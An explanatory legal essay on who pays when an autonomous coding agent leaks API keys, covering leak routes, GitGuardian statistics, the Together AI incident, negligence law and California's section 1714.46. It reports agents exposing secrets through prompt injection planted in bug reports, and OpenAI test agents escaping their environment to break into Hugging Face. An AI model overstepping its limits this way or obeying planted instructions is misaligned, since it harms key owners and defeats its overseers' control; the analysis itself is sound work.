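# Liability when an autonomous coding agent leaks third-party credentials

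## How coding agents leak credentials and who is hurt

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, runs commands and changes code with little or no approval of each step. Programmers give agents whole tasks, from fixing a bug to releasing a new version of a program. Many of these tasks involve credentials, meaning the API keys, tokens and passwords that let whoever holds them use an account or service. An API key is a long string of characters that one program sends another to gain access. If an agent puts a key where strangers can read it, a stranger can run up charges on the account or copy its data. Because nothing in the key ties it to a person, the service may treat the stranger's requests as the owner's.

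Who bears the cost of a leaked credential depends on the law of negligence and defective products, the contracts between the companies, and any insurance they have bought. The answer differs between the United States and the European Union, and among US states. Coding agents complicate the question because the company that loses money often had no say in choosing the agent, and the company that built the agent may never have seen the key.

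Coding agents need access to databases, cloud accounts and other services to be of much use, and programmers often keep the credentials for those services in plain text on the same machine, as GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells software for finding leaked secrets, pointed out in August. The best count of such credentials comes from an attack that did not require AI agents. In late 2025, the malicious software Shai-Hulud 2 harvested files from programmers' computers and from the servers that build their programs. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzes those files and reports 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked, and each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

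### The parties, and two kinds of key

The deploying firm is the company or programmer that runs the coding agent. It buys the agent from a tool vendor, which decides what the agent may do without asking, what its default settings are and where it stores them. A model provider supplies the AI model inside the tool. Anthropic is both a tool vendor and a model provider, since it sells the agent Claude Code and makes the Claude models. Sometimes another company runs the models. The tool vendor Cursor, for example, ran some of its models on machines at an outside company, Fireworks, until an attack in the autumn of 2026.

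The parties on the other side are the key issuer, which is the service that issued the credential and that a thief can use it to access, and the credential owner, whose name is on the account. The thief causes the harm most directly, but victims can rarely find the thief, let alone collect money, so the dispute over who pays is usually among the other five parties.

A third-party credential is one that opens an outside service, or that belongs to a client or customer of the deploying firm. Suppose a cloud company issues the firm a key to the firm's own account. If the firm's agent leaks the key and a thief runs up charges with it, the cloud company bills the firm. To get its money back, the firm must turn to the tool vendor, the model provider or the goodwill of the cloud company. Now suppose a client gives the firm a key to the client's account so that the firm can look after the client's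 website. If that key leaks, the cloud company bills the client, who did nothing but trust the firm. The firm bears the loss only if some rule, contract or commercial pressure shifts it back from the client.

A leaked key can expose data as well as run up charges. A key to the firm's own account may give access to other people's data, in which case the leak harms them as well as the firm. Early in 2026 GitGuardian found more than 180 leaked secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant. One of them, a token for the note-taking service Notion, gave access to a healthcare company's entire corporate documentation.

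### How a key gets out

The simplest way for a coding agent to leak a credential is to commit it to a public repository. A repository holds a project's code and the history of every change, and a commit is one saved set of changes. Anyone can read the public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. If an agent writes a working key into a program to make a test pass, then commits the program and uploads it there, it has published the key. Deleting the line afterwards does little, because the history keeps the older version. The danger ends when someone revokes (cancels) the key, but people are slow to do this. More than 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when the company retested them in January 2026.

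A key can also leak through a prompt or a log, where fewer people think to look. An agent sends text to its model, and if it has just read a settings file, that text may include the file's contents. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, described a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables stored on the machine instead and exposed live passwords. About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data began entirely outside code repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira.

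Some keys leak because a tool or its user saved them in a file. Many projects now contain instruction files for agents, and Radware's *The New .env* documents people pasting working keys into them, assuming the files are private. Some agents also add keys to memory files without being asked. The keys leak when these files go into a public repository with the rest of the project. Saved command approvals in Claude Code have leaked keys in the same way. In *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, Smith (2026) reported 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. GitGuardian found another 24,008 different secrets, 2,117 of them valid, in public settings files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. It partly blamed popular setup guides, which often tell readers to paste the key directly into the file.

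When a key goes to the vendor, its safety depends on the vendor and the vendor's suppliers. Cursor kept records of agent sessions from customers who had not switched on its Privacy Mode, and shared some of those records with Fireworks for training models. Fireworks exposed the access key that Cursor had issued to it. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, of 13 November 2026, an attacker used that key to copy the records and found credentials in a small number of them, because Cursor had not removed every credential. The attacker used those credentials to get into other services that Cursor used, and found more credentials there that users had sent to the support team. Cursor said that fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. It sent those customers a list of keys to replace, and asked the services that had issued the keys to revoke them. xAI's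 Grok Build collected far more, since it uploaded whole repositories along with any old keys in their history, as Live in the Future and Hyrax (2026) described.

Credentials can leak through deliberate attacks as well as through carelessness or faulty products. Coding agents read text written by outsiders, such as bug reports, and AI models do not reliably separate the text they should work on from the instructions they should follow. An outsider who plants instructions in that text can sometimes get the agent to reveal a secret. Security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University did this with agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. In its August article, GitGuardian reviewed three incidents in which outsiders could exploit an agent or its settings, and concluded that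 the access the agent already had determined how far the damage could go after the initial exploit. The deploying firm usually has a lot of control over that access.

### How often it happens

People leaked keys long before coding agents existed. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits written with Claude Code's help accounted for only 0.9% of those secrets, but they made up an even smaller share, 0.4%, of everything the company scanned. It found that 3.2% of Claude Code-assisted commits leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

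To get these figures, GitGuardian scanned about 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 and identified Claude Code's by the "Co-Authored" mark in the commit. This method is easy to apply at scale, but it misses agent-written commits that lack the mark. The 1.5% figure also covers all public commits, including AI-assisted ones, so it doesn't isolate what people do unaided.

The yearly average also conceals a rise and fall. The rate for Claude Code climbed to 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August 2025, roughly 2.4 times the rate for commits by people alone. By December it was down to 13 per 1,000, level with them. GitGuardian noted that the drop coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September, and suggested that either the models or the way people worked with them had improved. (The two sets of numbers do not quite fit together. A yearly average of 3.2% cannot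 lie above a highest month of 3.1%, least of all when use was heavy in December, so the company presumably counted a little differently in each.)

Commit size may also explain some of the gap in leak rates. From April onward, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as other commits, so there was more code in which to leave a key.

GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone. The company writes in its report that "the developer remains firmly in control of the commit," where "developer" means the programmer at the keyboard, who can ignore a warning or ask for the key to go into the file. This is fair when a programmer reads each change before accepting it, but much less convincing when an agent commits on its own. The figures do not separate these two ways of working, and they cannot show whether the agent or the programmer caused any particular leak. They also end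 in December 2025, and the tools have changed since. Still, they make it hard for a firm that runs a coding agent today to argue in court that a leaked key was unforeseeable.

### The Together AI incident

On 21 November 2026 Together AI, which runs AI models for other companies, notified customers that an outsider had obtained some of the prompts they had sent it in June and July (*Security event*, 2026). The company named its own coding agent as the source of the leak. Faisal (2026) went through the disclosure in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*.

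Together AI collected samples of customers' requests to three models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, for routine software testing. Most of the samples came from four days between 24 June and 14 July. The company says it was authorized to collect them. It stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A coding agent working on *xorl*, a public repository that the company keeps on GitHub, committed a credential that gave access to the private repository.

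The company's automated scanning detected the credential, and the company reverted the commit, but by then somebody had used the stolen key to download the samples. The thief then searched the customers' prompts for credentials to other services and tested the ones they found.

Five of those were decoys that Dragos, a security company specialising in industrial systems, had planted as part of an experiment. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) described the experiment two days before Together AI's notice. Between July and November, HD Moore, the chief research officer of Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained invented secrets, such as a key to an empty account at Amazon's cloud service or a web address that appeared nowhere else. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explained that the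 team put each secret in one prompt to one provider and never reused it. Moore also controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use a secret, so the team could trace an attempt to a single prompt and the provider that had received it.

Dragos used this method to find at least three providers that had lost customers' data, but it has not named them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that none of the three knew of the breach until the researchers contacted them, and that thieves had tried some of the keys within hours. OpenRouter is a service that passes prompts on to many companies that run models, and every company along the way can read the whole prompt. OpenRouter removed three providers from its list after hearing from the researchers.

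Proof of this quality is unusual. A real key may have sat in eight places on one machine and then passed through several companies' servers, so its owner will often be unable to show which place or company leaked it. A claimant who cannot show this has a weak case, even if everyone involved was careless. The decoys also provide no evidence of how much harm a leak causes, because the accounts they opened were empty.

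When Together AI published its notice, it was still reviewing whether the thief had also found real credentials among its samples. It had hired outside investigators and was working with law enforcement. It said it had no reason to believe the thief had passed the data on, and that it understood the samples no longer existed.

Together AI listed four changes. It has moved to credentials that give less access or expire sooner, and to access without keys where a service supports it. It checks every proposed code change for credentials. New accounts now start with zero data retention, which means the company does not routinely store their prompts. It has also revised its rules for working with coding agents. Zero retention deserves some caution as a general remedy, because in two of the three breaches that Dragos found, the stolen requests included some that the researchers had marked for zero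 retention. The first change looks the strongest, because a key that had expired, or that opened only one harmless folder, would have been of little use to the thief whether an agent or an employee had published it.

This incident involved both kinds of key. The agent published a credential for Together AI's own account at an outside service. The thief searched for keys belonging to customers, who were not involved in the agent's work on *xorl*.

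### The standard case

Together AI has not published a figure for its customers' losses, and we need one to compare legal rules, so we invented the case below and all its numbers. We call it the standard case.

A small firm maintains software for a client using a coding agent, for which it pays the vendor $6,000 a year. The client has given the firm a key to its cloud account. The agent commits that key to a public repository, where a thief finds it. The cloud service bills the client $60,000 for the thief's use. The client spends another $140,000 investigating the breach and notifying the customers whose data was in the account. Those customers lose $100,000 of their own. Nobody is physically hurt and no equipment breaks, so the whole $300,000 is financial loss.

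The chance of such a leak in any one year is 2%. Multiplying each loss by that chance gives its expected yearly cost:

| Loss | Who bears it at first | If the leak happens | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges for stolen use | The client | $60,000 | $1,200 |
| Investigation and notices | The client | $140,000 | $2,800 |
| Customers' own losses | The client's customers | $100,000 | $2,000 |
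| Total | | $300,000 | $6,000 |

The expected loss equals the price of the tool, so a vendor that had to bear all of it would spend its entire fee on this one risk. Before any law or contract applies, the vendor, the model provider and the firm whose agent published the key bear none of the loss. The client loses $200,000 and its customers lose $100,000.

Negligence law makes a company pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, if it owed that care to the person harmed. Under product liability law, those who make or sell a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm, often without proof that they were careless. A contract moves losses between the companies that signed it. For example, a liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other, and an indemnity is a promise to pay the other's specified losses or legal claims. Insurance pays for the losses a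 policy covers, and the insurer may then sue whoever caused them.

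## Who answers for the agent's act, and what care was owed

To sue in negligence, the client in the standard case has to name a defendant and identify something careless that the defendant did. But the agent made the commit that published the key. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot own money, owe a duty of care or be sued, and a court has to judge the conduct of a person or company instead. The deploying firm, the tool vendor and the model provider can each truthfully say that nobody on their staff told the agent to publish the key.

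### Tool or employee

One approach is to treat the agent as a tool. When a crane drops its load, a court examines how people chose, maintained and operated the crane. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers whose summaries of US law carry weight in court, took this view of software in 2006. A comment in its Restatement (Third) of Agency classed computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

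The alternative is to treat the agent like an employee. Employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work even if they hired, trained and supervised them well, a rule that lawyers call *respondeat superior*. The client would then only have to show that the agent did something a reasonably careful programmer would not have done, and committing a working key to a public repository surely qualifies. If the agent is a tool, the client has to show that a human made a careless decision, such as giving the agent a key with far more access than the job needed. The choice matters most to a firm that took every sensible precaution, because it would be liable if the agent is treated as an employee but probably not if it is treated as a tool.

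Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin come close to the employee approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They accept that the people and organizations behind a program are responsible for it. But they worry that many legal rules, in defamation and copyright for example, depend on what the person who caused the harm knew or intended. If programs have no intentions, a company might escape those rules by having a program do the work. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this with objective standards, under which a court compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done and need not discover what anyone was thinking. They add that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lighten a company's duty of care.

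Negligence is an objective standard, so the agent's lack of intentions does not weaken the client's claim. The replacement principle matters more here. If a junior programmer had published the client's key, the firm would have been liable however closely it supervised its staff. Taken literally, the principle would make the firm liable for the agent's mistake on the same terms.

The main objection to the analogy is that an employer's liability rests on a wrong committed by the employee, who owed a duty, broke it and could also be sued, at least in theory. A program owes no duties, so there is no wrong for the firm to answer for. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the act would have been careless if an employee had done it. That test works when the leaked key was in plain view, but less well when an agent fails in a way that people don't. Udinmwen's coding assistant read every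 variable stored on the machine because it could not find a configuration file, and it is hard to say what a careful person would have done in its place.

It is also unclear under the employment analogy which company is the employer. A programmer normally has one employer, which assigns the work, provides the training and can dismiss the programmer. With a coding agent, the firm assigns the work, the vendor sets the permissions, and the model provider trained the model and may replace it. For now, the tool approach describes US law better, and the rest of the client's case depends on finding a careless human decision.

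The analogy would not be much more useful under European law. English courts also require a wrong by the employee before they hold the employer liable. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer can escape liability for an assistant's act by proving that it chose and supervised the assistant carefully, so a German court that treated the agent as an assistant would still judge the firm's own care. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault led to an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, which leaves negligence to the law of each member state.

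### California's rule against blaming the AI

A company might try to avoid liability by blaming the program itself. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong advice about claiming a bereavement fare, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis prepared for lawmakers, used the case to explain why the state might want a law on this defense.

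The bill became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, raise other defenses, and point to the fault of other people or companies.

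Under California law, the deploying firm, the vendor and the model provider usually cannot defend themselves by blaming the agent, because the firm used it and the other two developed it. A vendor that adapts another company's model has probably modified it as well. Together AI named its own coding agent as the source of its leak, but it could not use that as a defense if a customer sued it under that law.

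The section changes less than this might suggest. When the committee analyzed the bill, it knew of no defendant who had won with the defense, and it noted that claimants would still have to prove every part of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded that the bill would not make anyone's case easier to prove. The client still has to show that the firm owed it care, failed to take that care, and caused a loss as a result.

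TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final wording of section 1714.46 should prevent that, but it leaves judges with an awkward line to draw, because the same evidence often shows both that an agent acted independently and that its behavior was unpredictable. The firm cannot argue that the agent published the key on its own, but it may argue that no careful firm would have expected an agent to behave that way. The second argument is weak where an agent simply commits a key, since GitGuardian has published leak rates for that, and stronger where nobody had seen the failure before.

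The section also oddly lists evidence about causation and foreseeability under "any other affirmative defense." Defendants ordinarily have to prove affirmative defenses, but in a negligence case the claimant has to prove causation. The committee's analysis suggests that the legislature did not shift that burden to defendants, though a creative lawyer might argue that it did.

### The two suits against OpenAI

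Two cases in San Francisco Superior Court may produce the first rulings on who is liable for an autonomous agent's acts. Both arose in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed the earlier suit on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, Penal Code section 502, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission. LASST relies on section 1714.46 to bar OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents did the hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of the suit.

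However, nobody hacked LASST, and section 502 allows only the owner or lessee of the computers or data to sue for compensation. LASST therefore brought its claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private parties to sue over a business practice that breaks some other law, but only if they lost money or property because of it. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and others about the incident. Its argument that this counts as a loss has some support, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna.

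LASST wants its legal fees and an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. It seeks no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit." Hugging Face is not a party (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was doing nothing.

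California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and so created a public nuisance (in law, an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares). The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public and its users about its testing, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, the state wants an injunction and fines of $2,500 per violation. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, it also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

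OpenAI replied that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. As of 17 November, the court had not ruled in the state's case and there was no sign that OpenAI had responded in court, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). No ruling in LASST's suit has been reported either.

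Neither case would compensate anyone for a leaked key, and LASST's main claim would be hard to adapt to a leak because OpenAI's agents entered a system without permission. In the standard case, the agent had the client's permission to use its account, and the thief broke in. Section 502 also makes it an offense to knowingly provide someone with a means of unauthorized access. That sounds a lot like publishing a key, but a firm whose agent commits a key by mistake does not know that it has done so until later.

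Section 1714.46 does not establish the missing knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST evidently saw this difficulty, because it also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." Ayres and Balkin were concerned about this kind of rule, which depends on what the defendant knew. If the court treats the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's, companies that run agents will face a much greater risk of liability under laws that require intent. A negligence claim over an accidental leak would hardly change, because it does not require the client to prove intent.

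The state's argument about foreseeability applies more directly to a leak case. Stanciuc reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. A company that has seen the same kind of failure many times can hardly claim the next one was unforeseeable, and a client could use a firm's earlier leaks or ignored scanner alerts to make the same argument.

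Anthropic, which sells AI agents, warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market debut that customers and users might bring claims over the actions of rogue agents and that the legal framework was uncertain. Reuters reported the warning in *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), based on a copy it saw in September. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that the company was also unsure how far its contracts would protect it. In the version it filed publicly on 26 October, Anthropic said that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

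Companies going public have to disclose their risks and have good reason to list too many, so these warnings are not admissions. Anthropic's list ran to 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Also, the warning Reuters reported is about claims from customers and users, and the client in the standard case is neither, since it never bought or used the agent.

### Who owed care to whom

Section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. Since *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the state's courts have made exceptions to this general duty only for clear reasons of policy. They consider, among other things, how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, and what burden a duty would impose. Purely financial loss is a well-known exception, which the next section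 covers. The parties in the standard case differ in how closely their conduct is connected to the harm.

The deploying firm had the most direct control over the client's key. It accepted the key for a particular job, decided where to store it and chose to run an agent that could reach it, so a court is very unlikely to find that it owed the client no care at all. Whether it also owed care to the client's customers is less certain, because it never dealt with them. But it knew, or could easily have found out, that the key opened an account containing their data.

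The tool vendor never saw the key and had no contract with the client. But it controlled how the agent behaved for every firm that used it, including whether the agent could read settings files without asking, whether it checked its own commits for keys, and where it saved things. A vendor today knows that its customers keep credentials on the same machines as its product, so the harm is foreseeable even though the vendor cannot know which client will suffer it. The same design decisions can also support a claim for defective design, which falls under a different body of rules.

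A model provider that sells its model through another company's tool is further removed from the leak than the tool's maker. It doesn't choose the tool's permissions and may not know that the tool writes code. But it does influence how readily the model copies a key into a file. Claude Code's leak rate fell around the release of a new model, which is some evidence that this influence matters. I expect a court would be reluctant to find a duty where the provider supplied only a general-purpose model, and more willing where the provider also sells the tool, as Anthropic does.

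The key issuer and the client also have responsibilities. The issuer decides whether its keys expire, whether customers can cap their spending, and how quickly it reacts when a key appears in public. Its duties to the client come mostly from their contract. Section 1714(a) also makes an exception to liability to the extent that injured people brought the injury on themselves through their own lack of care. If the firm asked for a key to one folder and the client sent an administrator's key because that was quicker, the firm will cite this exception, as section 1714.46 allows.

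### The Hand test

Once a court finds a duty, it has to decide how much care was enough. Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under Hand's formula, the owner is careless if the burden of taking adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). He found the owner partly at fault for leaving the barge unattended during working hours.

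Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it prevents. In the standard case, the expected loss is $6,000 a year. The firm could have used keys that gave access only to what the job required and expired quickly, which would have halved the damage from a leak without making one less likely. Or it could have paid someone to review every commit the agent made, which would have halved the chance of a leak.

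| Precaution | Cost per year | Chance of a leak | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $300,000 | $6,000 | |
| Narrow, short-lived keys | $1,000 | 2% | $150,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Human review of every agent commit | $4,000 | 1% | $300,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The firm was careless not to use narrow keys, which would have cost $1,000 and prevented $3,000 of expected loss. Skipping the review was not careless, because a review would have cost $4,000 to prevent the same $3,000.

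The order in which the firm adopts them matters a little, because each prevents less loss once the other is in place. If the firm already uses narrow keys, review prevents only another $1,500 a year and is even harder to justify. If it already reviews every commit, adding narrow keys also saves only $1,500, but that is still more than their $1,000 cost. Narrow keys would be worth their cost even if a court ignored the customers' $100,000, since they would then save $2,000.

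The conclusion about review is less certain. If the firm uses ordinary keys, reviewing every commit becomes worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds $400,000 or the yearly chance of a leak exceeds about 2.7%. The possible loss could easily be above that threshold if the firm has a hospital as a client, and the chance of a leak might be if the firm has already had two. Review could also cost less, for instance if someone checked only commits to public repositories.

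The Hand formula includes everyone's losses, even though the firm would bear none of them at first. A firm that considered only its own costs would find neither precaution worth buying, and the test is supposed to correct that.

The same arithmetic applies to the vendor. If it could add a check to the agent that reduced the chance of a leak from 2% to 1.8%, that would prevent $600 of expected loss a year for each customer like this firm. Since the vendor writes the check once and ships it to everybody, the cost per customer may be only a few dollars. The vendor can therefore be careless for leaving out a precaution that would be too expensive for any one firm to build.

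Courts rarely do this calculation with actual numbers. California judges tell juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula. The probability is usually the hardest number to find. GitGuardian's figure of 3.2% for Claude Code is a share of public commits and doesn't directly measure the chance that a given firm will leak a working key in a given year. An expert witness would need many assumptions to estimate that chance from it. Even so, the comparison explains why it is so hard to excuse leaving out some precautions, such as an expiry date on a key, whose value a jury can see without calculating anything.

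### What other firms do, and what the guidance recommends

Without reliable numbers, lawyers turn to what similar businesses do. Evidence of custom helps a jury see which precautions are practical, but it doesn't settle what care was owed. Hand also wrote the best-known opinion on this point, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

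Firms that run coding agents would have a similar problem if they relied on custom. Many programmers keep keys in plain text, and pasting keys into settings files is a step in popular setup guides, so a firm could easily prove that it followed common practice. The client would answer that a safer method was cheap and well known, which is easiest to prove with published security guidance.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, publishes a catalog of security controls as Special Publication 800-53. One control limits each user and process to the access its task requires. Another is meant to keep unencrypted, unchanging passwords and keys out of applications and stored files. Federal agencies must apply the catalog, but it is voluntary for most private firms. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security advice, recommends short-lived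 credentials in its guide to managing secrets. Its 2025 list of the main risks in applications built on language models includes "excessive agency," its term for giving an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs.

None of this guidance is legally binding on the firm in the standard case, so ignoring it cannot create the presumption of negligence that can arise in California from breaking a statute or regulation. An expert witness can still use it to show what a careful firm would have known, and specific guidance is the most persuasive. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the Senate committee quoted at length, is mostly about how to think about AI risks, so a client would struggle to use it to prove that a particular key should have expired. The control on unencrypted keys is more useful to the client because it describes almost exactly what went wrong.

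The guidance is also fairly consistent with the arithmetic. NIST and OWASP both favor narrow access, which passed the Hand test easily. OWASP also recommends human approval, but only for actions with serious consequences. Publishing code to a public repository could count as such an action, but most commits would not. A firm can therefore follow the advice for a fraction of the $4,000 by requiring a person to approve every public release and letting the agent make private commits unattended.

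Under California's Evidence Code, a claimant can't prove negligence by showing that the defendant took new precautions after the event. A customer suing Together AI, for example, could not use its switch to narrower, shorter-lived credentials as proof that it had been careless before. The rule is meant to keep companies from putting off repairs for fear of how they will look in court. It protects only the company that made the change, but other firms can read Together AI's notice, and a claimant who sues one of them over a later leak can ask why it didn't do the same.

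### Approving a command

Many coding agents prompt the user for approval before running a command or changing a file, and let the user turn these prompts off for some or all actions. If a programmer reviews and approves a commit that contains a key, it no longer matters whether the agent counts as a tool or an employee. A human employee has made a mistake, and the firm answers for it as it would for any other employee's mistake at work.

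Whether the approval was careless depends on what the programmer could see. A key is much easier to miss in the middle of a thousand-line change than on its own line in a ten-line one, and Claude Code's commits tend to be long. People who have already clicked "yes" forty times that morning do not read the next request closely. The firm can fairly argue that the vendor designed the requests and knew how people would respond to them.

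If the firm turned approvals off, a court would look at that earlier decision instead. On the figures above, it was careless to let the agent work unattended with access to a broad, permanent key. Letting it commit without review was not careless in itself, because the review cost more than it was worth. Warnings make the decision to turn approvals off harder to defend. Anthropic named the Claude Code option that skips approval requests "dangerously-skip-permissions," so a firm that used it can't easily claim it wasn't warned. If a vendor ships its agent with approvals already off, the decision was at least partly the vendor's.

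Having a reviewer can weaken a firm's legal position. If the reviewer carelessly approves the key, the firm may be liable for the mistake. A firm that never had a reviewer is twice as likely to leak a key, yet it can argue, with support from the Hand test, that it didn't need a reviewer. It would still have to explain why it didn't use narrow keys, and the client's lawyer would do much better to ask about that than about who approved the key.

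## When a thief's act or a purely financial loss blocks a negligence claim

A client can prove that the firm was careless with the client's key and still lose the case. The firm will argue that the loss was caused by the thief who ran up the charges and copied the data, but courts usually reject that argument. Its stronger argument is that the leak injured nobody and damaged no property, because American courts often refuse to award damages for financial loss alone.

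### What the firm's carelessness caused

A claimant must first prove factual cause, meaning that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. California juries decide whether the carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which usually leads to the same answer.

In the standard case, the test limits what the client can claim for the firm's clearest mistake, which was to give its agent a broad, permanent key. The agent would still have published a narrow, short-lived key, but the loss would have been $150,000 instead of $300,000, so this mistake caused only $150,000 of the loss. To claim the full $300,000, the client needs to find a mistake without which there would have been no leak, such as a programmer approving a ten-line commit with the key in plain view. A careless approval is harder to prove than the mistake of giving the agent a broad key.

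The client must also show that the thief got the key from the agent's commit and not from another copy. This is hard because a cloud service's logs don't usually record where someone found a key.

### A crime the firm should have expected

The claimant also has to prove legal cause, which American lawyers often call proximate cause. This requirement keeps a careless person from being liable for every consequence of a mistake, however remote. A later crime can break the link between the mistake and the loss, depending mainly on whether the defendant should have expected the crime.

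The American Law Institute's older summary of injury law, the Restatement (Second) of Torts, covers crimes by third parties in two sections. Under section 448, a crime breaks the causal link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm unless the defendant should have realized that the carelessness might give someone the opportunity to commit it. Under section 449, the crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. This closely fits a leaked key, since people keep keys secret to stop strangers from using them.

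In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied section 448 to stolen data. Thieves had taken personal and financial data on 62,000 current and former employees from the computers of UPMC, a hospital group, and used the data to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had stored the data without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. The court held that, if this was true, the theft was within the risk UPMC had created, and the thieves' crime did not remove UPMC's duty of care.

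Thieves also act quickly, which makes it harder to call their acts unforeseeable. In 2023, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks put Amazon cloud keys in public GitHub repositories and saw an attacker start using them within about five minutes. Within hours, thieves tried some of the decoys that Dragos had planted in AI prompts. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) describes a way to trace such attempts. In that study, researchers left the password to a decoy server in publicly readable cloud storage and changed it every hour. When someone tried a password, the researchers could tell when it had been collected and by which internet address. Thousands of addresses interacted with the storage.

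A firm that leaks a key should expect someone to try it. But these experiments do not measure how likely thieves are to abuse any particular key, because the researchers chose bait that thieves want and put it where thieves look. A real key in an obscure repository may sit there for months before anyone tries it.

### Slow thieves, ignored warnings and second keys

Suppose the thief in the standard case finds the key a year after the agent published it. The delay does not make the theft much less foreseeable, because keys often stay exposed for that long. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) traced working credentials on public web pages through nine snapshots of a web archive and found that they stayed public for 12 months on average, and 60 months in one case. Only about 10% disappeared in the first month, though cloud credentials disappeared faster than most. The thieves who broke into customers'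 accounts at the cloud company Snowflake in 2024 used some passwords stolen years earlier. A long delay also gives the firm, the client and the cloud service more time to notice the leak and revoke the key, so it is more likely to divide the blame among them than to end the firm's liability.

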